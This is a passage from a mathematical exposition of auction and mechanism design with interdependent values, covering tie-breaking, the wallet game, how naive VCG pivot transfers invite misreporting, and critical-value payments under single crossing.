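Suppose decision A is worth 10 to one farmer and 50 to the others, while decision B is worth 30 to him and 30 to the others. With $h_i = 0$, his transfer is 50 under A and 30 under B, so he ends up with 60 either way. No false report can give him more, because no decision has a larger total value. Honesty is therefore still a dominant strategy whether ties are broken randomly, as in the auction that Ciupan describes, or in a way that depends arbitrarily on the reports. The designer may care how ties are broken, since A costs 20 more in transfers to this farmer.

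### An object worth the same to both bidders

Now suppose two bidders have independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the object is worth

$$v_1 = v_2 = s_1 + s_2.$$

The object has a pure common value. The example is known as the wallet game, after a classroom game in Klemperer (1997), *Almost Common Value Auctions*, in which each player knows what is in their own wallet and the prize is the total. The surplus is $s_1 + s_2$, which is 1 on average, whoever gets the object. Every rule that always allocates the object is therefore efficient, and the tie-breaking rule determines the entire allocation.

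One such rule gives the object to the bidder with the highest signal, who pays twice the rival's signal. If bidder 1 wins, it gains

$$s_1 + s_2 - 2s_2 = s_1 - s_2.$$

Bidder 1's report doesn't affect this price, and winning is profitable exactly when $s_1 > s_2$. If the signals are 0.7 and 0.4, the winner pays 0.8 for an object worth 1.1. If the loser had won instead, it would have paid 1.4 and lost 0.3. Truthful reporting is therefore an ex-post equilibrium. Levin and Kagel (2003) explain in *Almost Common Values Auctions Revisited* that an ordinary second-price auction produces the same outcome if each bidder bids twice its own signal.

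Alternatively, the designer can choose the winner by coin flip and charge it the rival's reported signal. A bidder's report then affects neither its chance of winning nor its price, so the truthful equilibrium relies on bidders being honest when they are indifferent. Each bidder's report also sets the other's price.

Giving the object to the bidder with the lowest signal is just as efficient, but no price can make it truthful. To see why, fix the rival's signal at $r$ and consider two types of bidder 1, $a$ and $b$, with $a < r < b$. Type $a$ should win and type $b$ should lose. Let $t(a)$ and $t(b)$ be the transfers that follow these two reports, which may depend on $r$ in any way. Type $a$ must not gain by reporting $b$, and type $b$ must not gain by reporting $a$:

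$$a + r + t(a) \ge t(b), \qquad t(b) \ge b + r + t(a).$$

Together these imply $a + r \ge b + r$, which contradicts $a < b$. For example, let $r = 0.5$, $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$. Winning can cost at most 0.9 more than losing, since otherwise type $a$ would rather lose. But it has to cost at least 1.1 more, since otherwise type $b$ would pretend to be type $a$.

Weakening the equilibrium notion to Bayesian equilibrium doesn't help. Under this rule a bidder with signal $s_i$ wins with probability $1 - s_i$, and averaging the two inequalities over the rival's signal leads to the same contradiction. This step uses the signals' independence. Sato and Shirakawa note that if signals are correlated richly enough, some payment rule can implement almost any allocation, though only in the Bayesian sense.

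### Monotonicity in the agent's own signal

The proof works well beyond the wallet game. Fix the other bidders' signals, and let $q_i(z)$ be the probability that bidder $i$ gets the object when its own signal is $z$, and $v_i(z)$ what the object is then worth to it. In *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values* (Goyal and Narayanan, 2021), adding the incentive inequalities of two types $a < b$ gives

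$$[q_i(b) - q_i(a)]\,[v_i(b) - v_i(a)] \ge 0.$$

If a higher signal makes the object worth more to a bidder, it must not lower the bidder's chance of winning. For decisions other than the sale of an object, if the decision moves from $x'$ to $x''$ when the agent's signal rises, the higher type must value that move at least as much as the lower type does. The condition must also hold at ties, so an efficient rule that is monotone everywhere else still fails if the tie-breaking rule reverses the order.

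Goyal and Narayanan also prove the converse for values that are convex and non-decreasing in the bidder's own signal. With signals that start at 0, and if the lowest type earns nothing, bidder $i$'s expected payment is

$$p_i = q_i(s_i)\,v_i(s_i) - \int_0^{s_i} q_i(z)\,v_i'(z)\,dz.$$

Both prices in the wallet game follow from this formula. If the highest signal wins, bidder 1 wins when its signal is above $r$ and then pays $(s_1 + r) - (s_1 - r) = 2r$. This is a critical-value payment, the object's value at the lowest signal at which bidder 1 would still win. With the coin flip, $q_1$ is always one half and the expected payment is $r/2$, so the winner pays $r$.

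The condition has one exception, which is that a bidder's chance of winning can vary freely where its signal doesn't affect its value. Suppose the object is worth the larger of the two signals, and the rival's signal is 0.6. Then types 0.2 and 0.4 both value it at 0.6. The designer can give type 0.2 a half chance of winning and type 0.4 a quarter chance, and charge either type 0.6 if it wins. Both types earn zero whichever of the two signals they report. But types above 0.6 must have at least a half chance. Goyal and Narayanan call this weaker requirement "eventual monotonicity".

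### Equal surplus, different revenue

Tied decisions can split the surplus differently. In the wallet game, the average surplus is 1 whether the highest signal wins or a coin flip decides. If the highest signal wins, the seller earns $2/3$ on average, because the lower signal averages $1/3$, and the bidders keep $1/3$. With the coin flip, the seller earns $1/2$ and the bidders keep $1/2$.

Bulow and Klemperer (1998), in *Prices and the Winner's Curse*, explain the gap through the winner's marginal revenue, which in this example is the object's value minus $1 - s_i$. The expected price equals the winner's expected marginal revenue if the lowest type earns nothing. Giving the object to the bidder with the highest signal therefore raises the most revenue when signals are uniform.

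This ranking depends on the distribution of signals. In another of their examples, three bidders have signals of at least 1, the chance that a signal exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$, and the object is worth almost exactly the sum of the signals. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, brings in 4.4 on average. But even a bidder with the lowest possible signal expects the object to be worth $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$, so all three will pay 5, and the seller can charge that price and draw the winner by lot.

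The ranking also depends on how the signals determine the value. *Countering the winner's curse* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2020) studies an object worth the highest of the bidders' signals and shows that if the seller should always sell, the best mechanism is a posted price that every type accepts. With two uniform signals, a second-price auction earns $1/3$ on average, while a posted price of $1/2$ always sells and so earns $1/2$, though the winner sometimes pays more than the object is worth. The coin flip in which the winner pays the rival's signal also earns $1/2$ on average, and the winner never overpays.

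A designer may also care how evenly the bidders share the gains. *Equitable Auctions* (Finster, Loiseau and colleagues, 2024) shows that with independent signals, any monotone allocation rule has a payment rule that equalises realised surplus across all bidders, including the losers, and makes truthful reporting a Bayesian equilibrium.

The tie in the wallet game also allows many outcomes within a single auction format. For any $\beta > 1$, Bulow and Klemperer find an equilibrium of the ascending auction in which bidder 1 drops out at $\beta s_1$ and bidder 2 at $\beta s_2/(\beta - 1)$. The equilibrium is symmetric when $\beta = 2$. If $\beta = 3$, bidder 1 wins whenever $2s_1 > s_2$, and the average price falls to $5/8$. As $\beta$ grows, bidder 1 wins almost every time and the average price approaches $1/2$.

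### How a small change in values can break the tie

Levin and Kagel break the wallet game's tie by adding a small private advantage $\varepsilon s_2$ to bidder 2's value. The efficient rule is then unique, because bidder 2 should always win. In the equilibrium they study, bidder 2 does always win, and the average price drops from $2/3$ to $1/2$ however small $\varepsilon$ is. With two or more ordinary bidders besides the advantaged one, they find an equilibrium in which a small advantage has only a small effect on prices.

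A small change in the other direction is worse for the designer. Suppose each bidder's signal counts slightly less toward the bidder's own value than toward the rival's, so that $v_1 = (1 - \varepsilon)s_1 + s_2$ and $v_2 = s_1 + (1 - \varepsilon)s_2$. The bidder with the lower signal now has the higher value, by $\varepsilon$ times the gap between the signals. The only efficient rule is therefore to give the object to the bidder with the lower signal, and no price can make that rule truthful. However, giving the object to the bidder with the higher signal is truthful at a price of $2 - \varepsilon$ times the rival's signal, and the average loss in value is only $\varepsilon/3$.

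### Knife edges, regions and discrete signals

Most ties are less troublesome than the one in the wallet game. Suppose bidder $i$ values the object at $s_i + \tfrac12 s_j$. The bidders tie only when their signals are equal. Bidder 1 loses when $s_1 < s_2$ and wins when $s_1 > s_2$, so any tie-breaking rule keeps her chance of winning monotone in $s_1$. At the tie, the winner pays $\tfrac32 s_2$ for an object worth that amount, so both bidders are indifferent about who wins.

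A common assumption is that the type distribution has no atoms, meaning that no single type has positive probability. If the types have a joint density, a tie that occurs only on a line such as $2\theta_1 = \theta_2$ has probability zero, so how the designer breaks it cannot change expected surplus or expected revenue. Jehiel and Moldovanu rely on this when they treat the efficient rule as unique almost everywhere. Each alternative in their model has its own signal coordinates, so ties occur only on a thin slice of the possible signal profiles.

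Assuming that signals have no atoms doesn't rule out ties over a whole region of signals. In the wallet game, for example, the signals have no atoms, but the bidders tie with probability one.

Knife-edge ties can still matter in a posterior equilibrium. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, by Bergemann and colleagues, requires honesty to be optimal at every profile of types, including those with probability zero. Suppose bidder 1 values the object at $1 + s_1$, and bidder 2's value is lower by $(s_1 - s_2)^2$. Bidder 1 should win unless the signals are equal, in which case the two bidders tie. Suppose the designer gives the object to bidder 2 when they tie, and otherwise to bidder 1 at a price of 1.

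Honesty is then a Bayesian equilibrium, because each bidder expects a tie with probability zero whatever it reports. However, if both signals are 0.5, bidder 1 loses if it reports honestly, but by reporting 0.4 it would win an object worth 1.5 at a price of 1. Changing the price doesn't help, because types 0.4 and 0.6 win against this rival while type 0.5 loses, which violates monotonicity. The example is contrived, and the designer can repair it by breaking ties in favor of bidder 1.

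With discrete signals, ties can be common. If the signals in the wallet game can only be 0 or 1, how the designer breaks one tie can restrict how it breaks another. Eden, Feldman and colleagues describe this as propagation in *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018). A bidder who wins with one signal must also win with every higher signal, holding the others' signals fixed. Suppose the designer gives the object to the bidder with the lower signal when the signals differ. Each bidder then wins with a signal of 0 against a rival's 1, so each must also win when both signals are 1. They cannot both win, so the designer cannot choose a winner at each profile separately.

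One safeguard is to break ties by a ranking of the bidders fixed in advance. *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations* uses a lexicographic rule of this kind. A fixed ranking keeps the efficient rule monotone as long as a higher signal never reduces a bidder's lead over any rival. In the wallet game, the higher-ranked bidder then always wins and pays the other's signal, which earns the seller $1/2$ on average. In the contrived example, where bidder 1's lead shrinks as its signal approaches its rival's from below, the ranking works only if bidder 1 comes first.

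## Why a pivot transfer computed from reported signals rewards lying

The efficient decision depends on what the whole group knows, and an ordinary second-price auction doesn't collect that information. Maskin, in *Auctions and Efficiency*, gives an example with three bidders, whose values are

$$v_1 = s_1 + \tfrac23 s_2 + \tfrac13 s_3, \qquad v_2 = s_2 + \tfrac13 s_1 + \tfrac23 s_3, \qquad v_3 = s_3.$$

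Suppose $s_1 = s_2 = 1$. Bidder 1 should win if $s_3$ is slightly below 1, and bidder 2 should win if it is slightly above. But each bidder's sealed bid can depend only on its own signal, so the choice between bidders 1 and 2 cannot depend on $s_3$, and the wrong one sometimes wins.

The obvious remedy is to ask the bidders for their signals, but charging VCG payments based on their reports usually makes it profitable to lie. Under this procedure, the designer uses the reports to compute everyone's posterior value, chooses the best decision and charges payments as if the computed values were ordinary private values. The decision is always efficient if the reports are honest.

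### The naive transfer

Let $\theta'$ and $s'$ be the reported preference types and signals, and let $x' = x^*(\theta', s')$ be the decision that is efficient according to them. The naive adaptation of the Groves transfer is

$$t_i(\theta', s') = \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x', \theta'_j, s') + h_i.$$

Like the original, this transfer seems to let agent $i$ keep whatever the decision adds to the group's total surplus. In *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Mezzetti (2003) calls such an agent the residual claimant of the surplus.

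But $s'$ includes agent $i$'s own report, so agent $i$ can change both the decision and the designer's estimate of how much the others benefit from a given decision.

### Splitting the payoff from a lie

Suppose the others report honestly and agent $i$ may not, so that $s' = (s'_i, s_{-i})$. Agent $i$'s payoff is its true value for the decision plus its transfer. Adding and subtracting the others' true posterior values gives

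$$\underbrace{\sum_{j} v_j(x', \theta_j, s)}_{\text{true total surplus}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} \big[ v_j(x', \theta_j, s') - v_j(x', \theta_j, s) \big]}_{\text{misvaluation}} \;+\; h_i.$$

The true total surplus is computed from everyone's real signals, and it is largest when agent $i$ is honest, because honesty leads to the efficient decision. The misvaluation term is the gap between what the designer thinks the decision is worth to the others and what it is really worth to them. It is zero if agent $i$ reports its signal honestly. With private values it is always zero, and the argument reduces to the usual proof that VCG works. McLean and Postlewaite use a similar split to bound how much an agent can gain by lying.

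Now suppose agent $i$ exaggerates its signal slightly, and assume for the moment that $h_i$ does not depend on its report. If the decision varies smoothly with the reports, the small change in the decision costs almost no surplus, because the surplus is flat at its maximum. If the decision is who gets an object, a small lie usually leaves the winner unchanged and costs nothing at all. The misvaluation term is not flat, however. Its slope at the truth, and therefore the slope of agent $i$'s whole payoff, is

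$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\partial v_j(x^*, \theta_j, s)}{\partial s_i},$$

with the decision held fixed at the efficient one. If the slope is positive, agent $i$ gains by overstating its signal a little, and if it is negative, agent $i$ gains by understating it. The only agents with no room to do this are those whose signals are already at the end of the permitted range. Otherwise honesty cannot be an ex-post equilibrium unless the slope is zero at every profile of types. For honesty to be a Bayesian equilibrium, the slope has to average out to zero over the others' types.

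The slope is zero if values are private, if agent $i$'s signal adds nothing to what the others' signals already reveal, or if a change in the signal raises the expected values of some of the others by as much in total as it lowers those of the rest. None of these conditions is typical when agents hold useful information.

In a private-value VCG mechanism, a lie that doesn't affect the decision leaves the agent's payoff unchanged, as *Sequential mechanism design* (2007) proves. With interdependent values, such a lie can be the most profitable one available under the naive transfer, because it changes the agent's transfer without reducing surplus.

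### A winner that lowers its own price

Consider an auction with two bidders, whose values are

$$v_i = s_i + 0.5\, s_j.$$

Mezzetti studies the same form with a general weight between 0 and 1 on the rival's signal. Suppose the weight is 1/2, $s_1 = 10$ and $s_2 = 4$. The object is then worth $10 + 2 = 12$ to bidder 1 and $4 + 5 = 9$ to bidder 2. If both are honest, bidder 1 wins, pays bidder 2's value of 9 and gains 3.

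Bidder 1's own signal accounts for 5 of the 9 it pays. If it reports 6 instead of 10, the designer computes values of 8 for bidder 1 and 7 for bidder 2. Bidder 1 wins and pays 7 for an object still worth 12 to it, so it gains 5. In general, if bidder 1 reports $r$ and wins, it pays $4 + 0.5r$ and gains $8 - 0.5r$, so it wants to report the lowest signal that still wins. At $r = 4$ the designer computes a value of 6 for both bidders. If bidder 1 wins this tie, it pays 6 and gains 6, twice its gain from reporting truthfully.

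Whether a best lie exists depends on how the designer breaks ties:

- If ties go to bidder 1, its best report is exactly 4.
- If ties go to bidder 2, a report of 4 loses. Reporting 4.1 gains 5.95 and reporting 4.01 gains 5.995, so there is always a slightly better lie, and bidder 1 can approach a gain of 6 but never reach it.
- If a coin flip decides, a report of 4 gains 3 on average, and bidder 1 again prefers to report slightly more than 4.

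If the bidders can report only whole numbers and ties go to bidder 2, the best lie is 5, which gains 5.5. Honesty isn't optimal under any of these rules, since every report between 4 and 10 does better than the truth.

As Dasgupta and Maskin (2000) note in *Efficient Auctions*, the price in a second-price auction with private values is also the lowest bid with which the winner would still have won. Here the two differ. When bidder 1 is honest, the pivot transfer charges it bidder 2's computed value of 9, but bidder 1 would still win with a signal as low as 4, at which the object would be worth only 6 to bidder 1. A critical-value payment would charge 6.

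Bidder 1 doesn't need to know its rival's signal to profit from lying. Suppose the two signals are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A bidder with signal $s$ that reports $r$ against an honest rival wins when the rival's signal $y$ is below $r$. It then gains $s + 0.5y - (y + 0.5r)$, so on average it expects

$$\int_0^r (s - 0.5y - 0.5r)\, dy = sr - \tfrac34 r^2.$$

The bidder's expected payoff is largest at $r = \tfrac23 s$, where it equals $s^2/3$, compared with $s^2/4$ from reporting honestly. Honest reporting is therefore not even a Bayesian equilibrium, which agrees with McLean and Postlewaite's more general warning about this mechanism.

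### What happens when everyone lies

This symmetric auction has an equilibrium in which each bidder reports three quarters of its signal. The bidder with the higher signal still makes the higher report and wins, so the object goes to the right bidder despite the lying.

This depends on the bidders shading their reports by the same proportion. Suppose instead that bidder 1's value is $s_1 + 0.5s_2$ while bidder 2's value is $s_2$. Bidder 2 should win when $s_1 < s_2/2$, which happens a quarter of the time with uniform signals. Bidder 1's signal doesn't affect bidder 2's value, so bidder 1 cannot lower its price by misreporting. But if bidder 2 wins, it pays bidder 1's value, which rises with bidder 2's reported signal, so bidder 2 understates its signal.

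In one equilibrium, bidder 2 reports two thirds of its signal. Bidder 1 knows this, and therefore knows that the object is worth more to it than the designer calculates. To correct for this, bidder 1 reports twice its own signal, capped at 1. Bidder 2 then wins only when $s_1 < s_2/6$, which has probability 1/12.

The incentive to lie can be much stronger when the signals are about a shared state. *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2015) describes three bidders for an object whose value depends on which of two equally likely states holds. Each bidder receives a signal that is more likely than not to be right. A bidder with good news may report bad news because this lowers everyone's computed value, which lowers the price.

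For example, suppose the object is worth 100, 80 and 60 to the three bidders in the good state and nothing to any of them in the bad state, and that each signal is right 80 per cent of the time. Bidders 1 and 2 have good signals and bidder 3 has a bad one. The probability of the good state is 0.8, so bidder 1 wins an object worth 80 on average and pays 64. If bidder 1 reports a bad signal instead, the computed probability falls to 0.2 and the computed values fall to 20, 16 and 12. Bidder 1 still wins but pays only 16, so its average gain rises from 16 to 64.

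### Three versions of the pivot term

With private values, the designer has only one way to calculate what the others would get if agent $i$ were absent, but with interdependent values, the designer also has to decide whether the others would still have agent $i$'s information.

McLean and Postlewaite assume that they would, so their pivot term uses agent $i$'s report:

$$h_i = -\max_x \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x, \theta'_j, s').$$

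They justify this choice by imagining that the designer first collects the signals and publishes the resulting probabilities of the states, then runs an ordinary VCG mechanism. If the signals are honest, the remaining problem has private values, and this pivot term gives the standard VCG payment for it. An honest agent also never ends up worse off than if it had stayed out and received nothing.

But $h_i$ now depends on agent $i$'s report, so the slope has a second part. With $x_{-i}$ for the decision that would be best for the others alone, it becomes

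$$\sum_{j \neq i} \left[ \frac{\partial v_j(x^*, \theta_j, s)}{\partial s_i} - \frac{\partial v_j(x_{-i}, \theta_j, s)}{\partial s_i} \right].$$

In the auction with signals 10 and 4, bidder 2 gets nothing when bidder 1 wins, so the first of the two derivatives is zero. If bidder 1 were absent, bidder 2 would get the object, and bidder 2's computed value for it rises by 0.5 for each unit of bidder 1's reported signal. The slope of bidder 1's payoff in its own report is therefore $-0.5$, so bidder 1 gains by understating its signal.

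The designer can also calculate the pivot term from the others' signals alone, or omit the term. Suppose the signals are independent and each has a mean of 6. Without bidder 1's signal, the object is worth $4 + 3 = 7$ to bidder 2 on average, and without bidder 2's signal, it is worth $10 + 3 = 13$ to bidder 1. The table gives the payoffs, including transfers, when the other bidder is honest.

| Pivot term | Bidder 1 (winner), honest | Bidder 2 (loser), honest | Who gains by lying | Payoff the liar can approach |
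|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the agent's own report | 3 | 0 | Bidder 1, by understating towards 4 | 6 |
| Leaves out the agent's signal | 5 | −1 | Bidder 2, by overstating towards 10 | 2 |
| None | 12 | 12 | Bidder 2, by overstating towards 10 | 15 |

When the pivot term leaves out the agent's signal, the winner pays 7 for any report that wins, so it has no reason to shade. But the loser receives the winner's computed value minus a constant. Each extra unit in bidder 2's report raises bidder 1's computed value by 0.5, which raises bidder 2's transfer by the same amount. Bidder 2 therefore overstates its signal as far as it can without winning, since winning would give it a payoff of $9 - 13 = -4$. Leaving out the pivot term altogether gives the same incentives but costs the seller much more.

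Leaving out the agent's signal also means that an honest loser can have to pay. Bidder 2 pays 1 here because its below-average signal of 4 lowers bidder 1's computed value from 13 to 12. An honest bidder might reasonably refuse to take part in such an auction.

Lying can also cause the wrong bidder to get the object. Loiseau, Mauras and Xu (2026), in *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence*, consider two people who want to buy the same house. Alice would live in the house as it is, so she values it at 100 if it is in good condition and at 1 if it is not. Bob plans to rebuild it, so he values it at 10 either way. Only Bob knows its condition.

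Suppose the house is in good condition. If Bob reports this, Alice wins at a price of 10 and Bob gets nothing. If he reports that it is in bad condition, Alice's computed value falls to 1, and Bob wins at that price and gains 9. His lie cuts the true surplus from 100 to 10, but it cuts the price he must pay to displace Alice by more, from 100 to 1.

If the pivot term leaves out Bob's signal, he is instead tempted to lie when the house is in bad condition. If both conditions are equally likely, Alice's expected value without Bob's information is 50.5. If Bob truthfully reports the bad condition, he wins a house worth 10 to him and pays 50.5. If he says that the house is in good condition, Alice's computed value is 100, so she gets a house that is actually worth 1 to her, and Bob receives $100 - 50.5 = 49.5$.

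Loiseau and colleagues propose a coin flip, which is truthful and guarantees at least half of the best possible value on average. In this example, a seller can do better by charging Bob 10 whenever he wins. Bob then gets zero whatever he reports, so he has no reason to lie, and the house can always go to the person who values it most. But this works only because the condition of the house doesn't affect Bob's own value. If a good condition made the house worth 11 to Bob instead of 10, an efficient rule would have to give it to someone else when it was worth more to him, which violates monotonicity.

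### Passing off a taste as information

So far the bidders have lied only about what they know. When agents also have private tastes, they can combine two lies. The quadratic-loss example of Bergemann and colleagues, in which two agents choose a number $x$, shows how this works. Agent $i$'s payoff is

$$u_i = -(x - \theta_i - \omega)^2.$$

For instance, two partners may have to decide how much stock to order when demand $\omega$ is unknown. Partner $i$ would like to order $\theta_i$ more than demand.

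Let $\theta_1 = 3$, $\theta_2 = 1$ and let the posterior mean of demand be 10. Agent 1's ideal order is 13 and agent 2's is 11, so the efficient order is halfway between, at 12, and each agent loses 1. Each also loses the posterior variance of demand. Assume that this variance does not depend on the signals, as is the case when demand and the signals' errors are normally distributed. It then drops out of every comparison, so the figures below omit it.

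The designer computes agent 2's loss from the reports. If the reported tastes are $\theta'_1$ and $\theta_2$, the order differs from agent 2's apparent ideal by $(\theta'_1 - \theta_2)/2$, whatever the reported mean is. If agent 1 were absent, agent 2 would get its apparent ideal and lose nothing. Agent 1's pivot transfer is therefore

$$t_1 = -\tfrac14 (\theta'_1 - \theta_2)^2,$$

and an honest agent 1 pays 1. Its total cost is 2, which is its loss of 1 plus this payment.

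Agent 1 can move the order from 12 to 13 by exaggerating its taste, by reporting a signal that raises the posterior mean, or by combining the two.

| Agent 1's reported taste | Posterior mean after its report | Order | Agent 1's loss | Agent 1 pays | Agent 1's total cost | Agent 2's true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 10 (honest) | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
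| 3 | 11 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Agent 1 doesn't gain by exaggerating its taste. It gets the order it wants but pays a transfer of 4, which is exactly the loss agent 2 suffers. The transfer removes the incentive to exaggerate here because the designer has the right mean and so computes agent 2's loss correctly.

Overstating the mean by 1 gives the same order, but agent 1 still pays only 1, because the designer overestimates demand and concludes that agent 2 would also like a larger order. Agent 1's best lie is to claim agent 2's taste and overstate the mean by 2. The designer then thinks the partners agree on everything and charges agent 1 nothing for its ideal order. Agent 2's loss from the order rises from 1 to 4. Agent 2 also saves the payment of 1 that it would have made if both had been honest, so it ends up worse off by 2. The partners' combined loss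 from the order rises from 2 to 4.

The incentive to lie comes from the misvaluation term. If agent 1 reports its taste honestly and overstates the mean by $e$, the true surplus falls by $2e^2$ and the misvaluation term rises by $2e + e^2$. A small lie of $e = 0.1$ therefore lowers the surplus by 0.02 and raises the misvaluation term by 0.21. With any number of agents, the slope of the misvaluation term at $e = 0$ is twice the difference between agent $i$'s taste and the group's average taste, so the incentive is zero for an agent with exactly average tastes and strong for one with extreme tastes.

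None of the three versions of the pivot term solves this problem. Agent 2's loss at its apparent ideal order is zero whatever agent 1 reports, so including agent 1's report in the pivot term doesn't change agent 1's incentives. Agent 1 can also gain from lying without knowing agent 2's taste. If it expects $\theta_2$ to be 1 on average, and this taste is unrelated to demand, its best report is still to claim a taste of 1 and overstate the mean by 2, and it still gains 2 on average.

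Agent 2 can do the same in the other direction, claiming agent 1's taste and understating demand until the order falls to 11. If each agent knows the other's report and can report any value, each can always get its ideal order for free. But the order cannot be both 13 and 11, so at least one agent will always want to change its report. If reports are limited, the agents may push theirs to the edge of the permitted range, and the order will then depend on where the designer set the limit.

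The designer's basic problem is that it cannot tell taste from information. An honest agent with taste 1 and a signal that puts expected demand at 12 would make the same report as the lying agent 1. The honest agent imposes no loss on agent 2 and should pay nothing, but any charge on this report to deter the liar would also apply to the honest agent.

If the designer knew the two tastes, it could deter the lie about demand by charging agent 1 an extra $\theta_1 - \theta_2 = 2$ for each unit its signal raised the posterior mean. Overstating the mean by $e$ reduces agent 1's loss by $2e - e^2$, so after the charge of $2e$ it would be worse off by $e^2$. But the designer has only the reported tastes, and agent 1 can avoid this charge by reporting a taste of 1. A charge that deters lies about demand therefore has to depend on the agent's taste, while the pivot charge deters lies about taste only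 if the designer has the right signals. Bergemann and colleagues prove that in this example no transfer computed from the reports alone can deter both.

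## Critical-value payments and the single-crossing condition

In the earlier sale, each bidder values the object at $s_i + 0.5\,s_j$ and the signals are 10 and 4. Bidder 1 paid 9 under the pivot transfer, of which 5 came from its own signal, so it had an incentive to understate that signal. The generalised VCG auction removes this incentive by changing the price. The bidder with the highest computed value still wins, but it pays what the object would be worth to it at the lowest signal with which it would still have won.

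Here that lowest signal is 4, at which the object would be worth 6 to both bidders. Bidder 1 therefore wins and pays 6 with any report above 4. If it reports honestly, it gains $12 - 6 = 6$, the same gain it could approach by lying under the pivot transfer.

The pivot transfer charged 9 because it computed bidder 2's value at bidder 1's reported signal instead of at this critical signal.

The seller doesn't really give up the difference, because the payment of 9 assumed truthful reports, which the pivot auction doesn't induce. With signals uniform between 0 and 1, each bidder in that auction reported three quarters of their signal, and a winner with signal $s$ paid $0.75s$ on average. Under the critical-value payment, the winner pays one and a half times the rival's signal, which also averages $0.75s$. The general result behind this, which Bergemann, Shi and Valimaki (2008) cite in *Information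 Acquisition in Interdependent Value Auctions*, is that when signals are independent, every auction with an efficient allocation rule gives the bidders the same expected payoffs, up to a constant.

### Why honesty is an ex-post equilibrium

Suppose that everyone knows the preference types, so that each bidder's private information is a single number $s_i$, and write $v_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ for what the object is worth to bidder $i$. Its critical signal and its price if it wins are

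$$s_i^* = \min\{z : v_i(z, s_{-i}) \ge \max_{j \ne i} v_j(z, s_{-i})\}, \qquad p_i = v_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}).$$

Losers pay nothing. The proof that honesty is optimal when the others are honest has four steps:

1. The price $p_i$ depends only on the others' signals. Bidder $i$'s report can decide whether it pays this price, but cannot change it.
2. Bidder $i$ wins with every report above $s_i^*$ and loses with every report below it. This step needs the single-crossing condition.
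3. If bidder $i$'s true signal is above $s_i^*$, the object is worth at least $p_i$ to it, because its value rises with its own signal. Honesty wins the object at that price, and no other report can do better.
4. If its true signal is below $s_i^*$, the object is worth less than $p_i$ to it. Honesty loses the auction and costs nothing, whereas any report that wins would lead to a loss.

None of the steps uses bidder $i$'s beliefs about the others' signals, so truthful reporting is an ex-post equilibrium. A truthful bidder also never loses money. In the example, bidder 2 would have to report at least 10 to win, and would then pay 15 for an object worth 9 to it.

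Even with critical-value payments and single crossing, truthful reporting isn't a dominant strategy. If bidder 2 reported a signal of 9 instead of 4, a truthful bidder 1 would pay 13.5 for an object worth 12 to bidder 1.

### The single-crossing condition

Step 2 can fail if a bidder's signal is better news for a rival than for the bidder itself. The single-crossing condition rules this out by requiring that, for every pair of bidders $i$ and $j$,

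$$\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial s_i} \ge \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial s_i}.$$

Under single crossing, bidder $i$'s value can overtake a rival's as $i$'s signal rises, but it can never fall behind again. Dasgupta and Maskin require $i$'s signal to have a strictly larger marginal effect on $i$'s value than on rival $j$'s, but only at signals where the two tie for the highest value, since the winner can change only there. In the example, bidder 1's signal counts fully towards its own value and half towards its rival's, so the condition holds.

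The condition is necessary as well as sufficient for efficiency, apart from some special cases. Suppose that only agent 1 has a signal, and that

$$v_1 = s_1 + 2, \qquad v_2 = 2s_1.$$

Agent 1 should get the object when $s_1$ is below 2, and agent 2 should get it when $s_1$ is above 2. Type 1 of agent 1 values the object at 3 and should win, while type 3 values it at 5 and should lose. Let $p$ be the difference between what agent 1 pays when it wins and what it pays when it loses. Type 1 buys only if $p \le 3$, and type 3 abstains only if $p \ge 5$, so no $p$ satisfies both conditions.

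Paying agent 1 to lose doesn't help either. Type 3 would give up the object for a payment of 5, but type 1 would then claim to be type 3 and take the 5, because the object is worth only 3 to it. Weakening the equilibrium notion doesn't solve the problem, because agent 2 has no information for agent 1 to average over.

If $s_1$ is uniform between 0 and 4, an efficient rule would produce a surplus of 4.5 on average. But a truthful rule can never lower agent 1's chance of winning as its signal rises, and the best such rules produce only 4 on average. Always giving the object to the same agent achieves this, for either agent.

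Dasgupta and Maskin make the same argument with two oil drillers. Driller 1 has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 2 per unit, driller 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit, and oil sells for 4. Only driller 1 has tested the tract. It should drill if the test shows between half a unit and one unit of oil, and driller 2 should drill if the test shows more. Finding more oil therefore makes the tract more valuable to driller 1, but driller 1 should lose the tract if it finds more than one unit. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that only the winner can measure the oil afterwards and that signals are independent, since correlated signals would give the designer other tools.

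How often single crossing holds depends on what the signals measure. In a favourable case given by Dasgupta and Maskin, each bidder's value is the sum of a common component and a component of its own, and its signal is a noisy measure of that sum. Such a signal is more informative about the bidder's own value than about anyone else's.

Single crossing is much harder to satisfy when the signals are all about the same state. McLean and Postlewaite consider bidders who value an object at $\alpha_i \omega + \beta_i$, where $\omega$ is the unknown state. If bidder 1's signal raises the expected state by one unit, it raises bidder 1's value by $\alpha_1$ and bidder 2's by $\alpha_2$, so single crossing requires $\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2$. The same argument for bidder 2's signal gives $\alpha_2 \ge \alpha_1$, so both conditions hold only if $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$. The weaker condition, which applies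 only at ties, also fails when $\alpha_1 \ne \alpha_2$, unless the bidders never tie for the highest value.

### Transfers for decisions other than a sale

The same idea works for decisions that vary by degree, such as the size of an order. Bergemann and Välimäki (2002), in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, study efficient mechanisms at this level of generality. Let the decision $x$ be a number, and let $x^*(z, s_{-i})$ be the efficient decision when agent $i$'s signal is $z$. If agent $i$ reports $r$, the critical-value idea leads to the transfer

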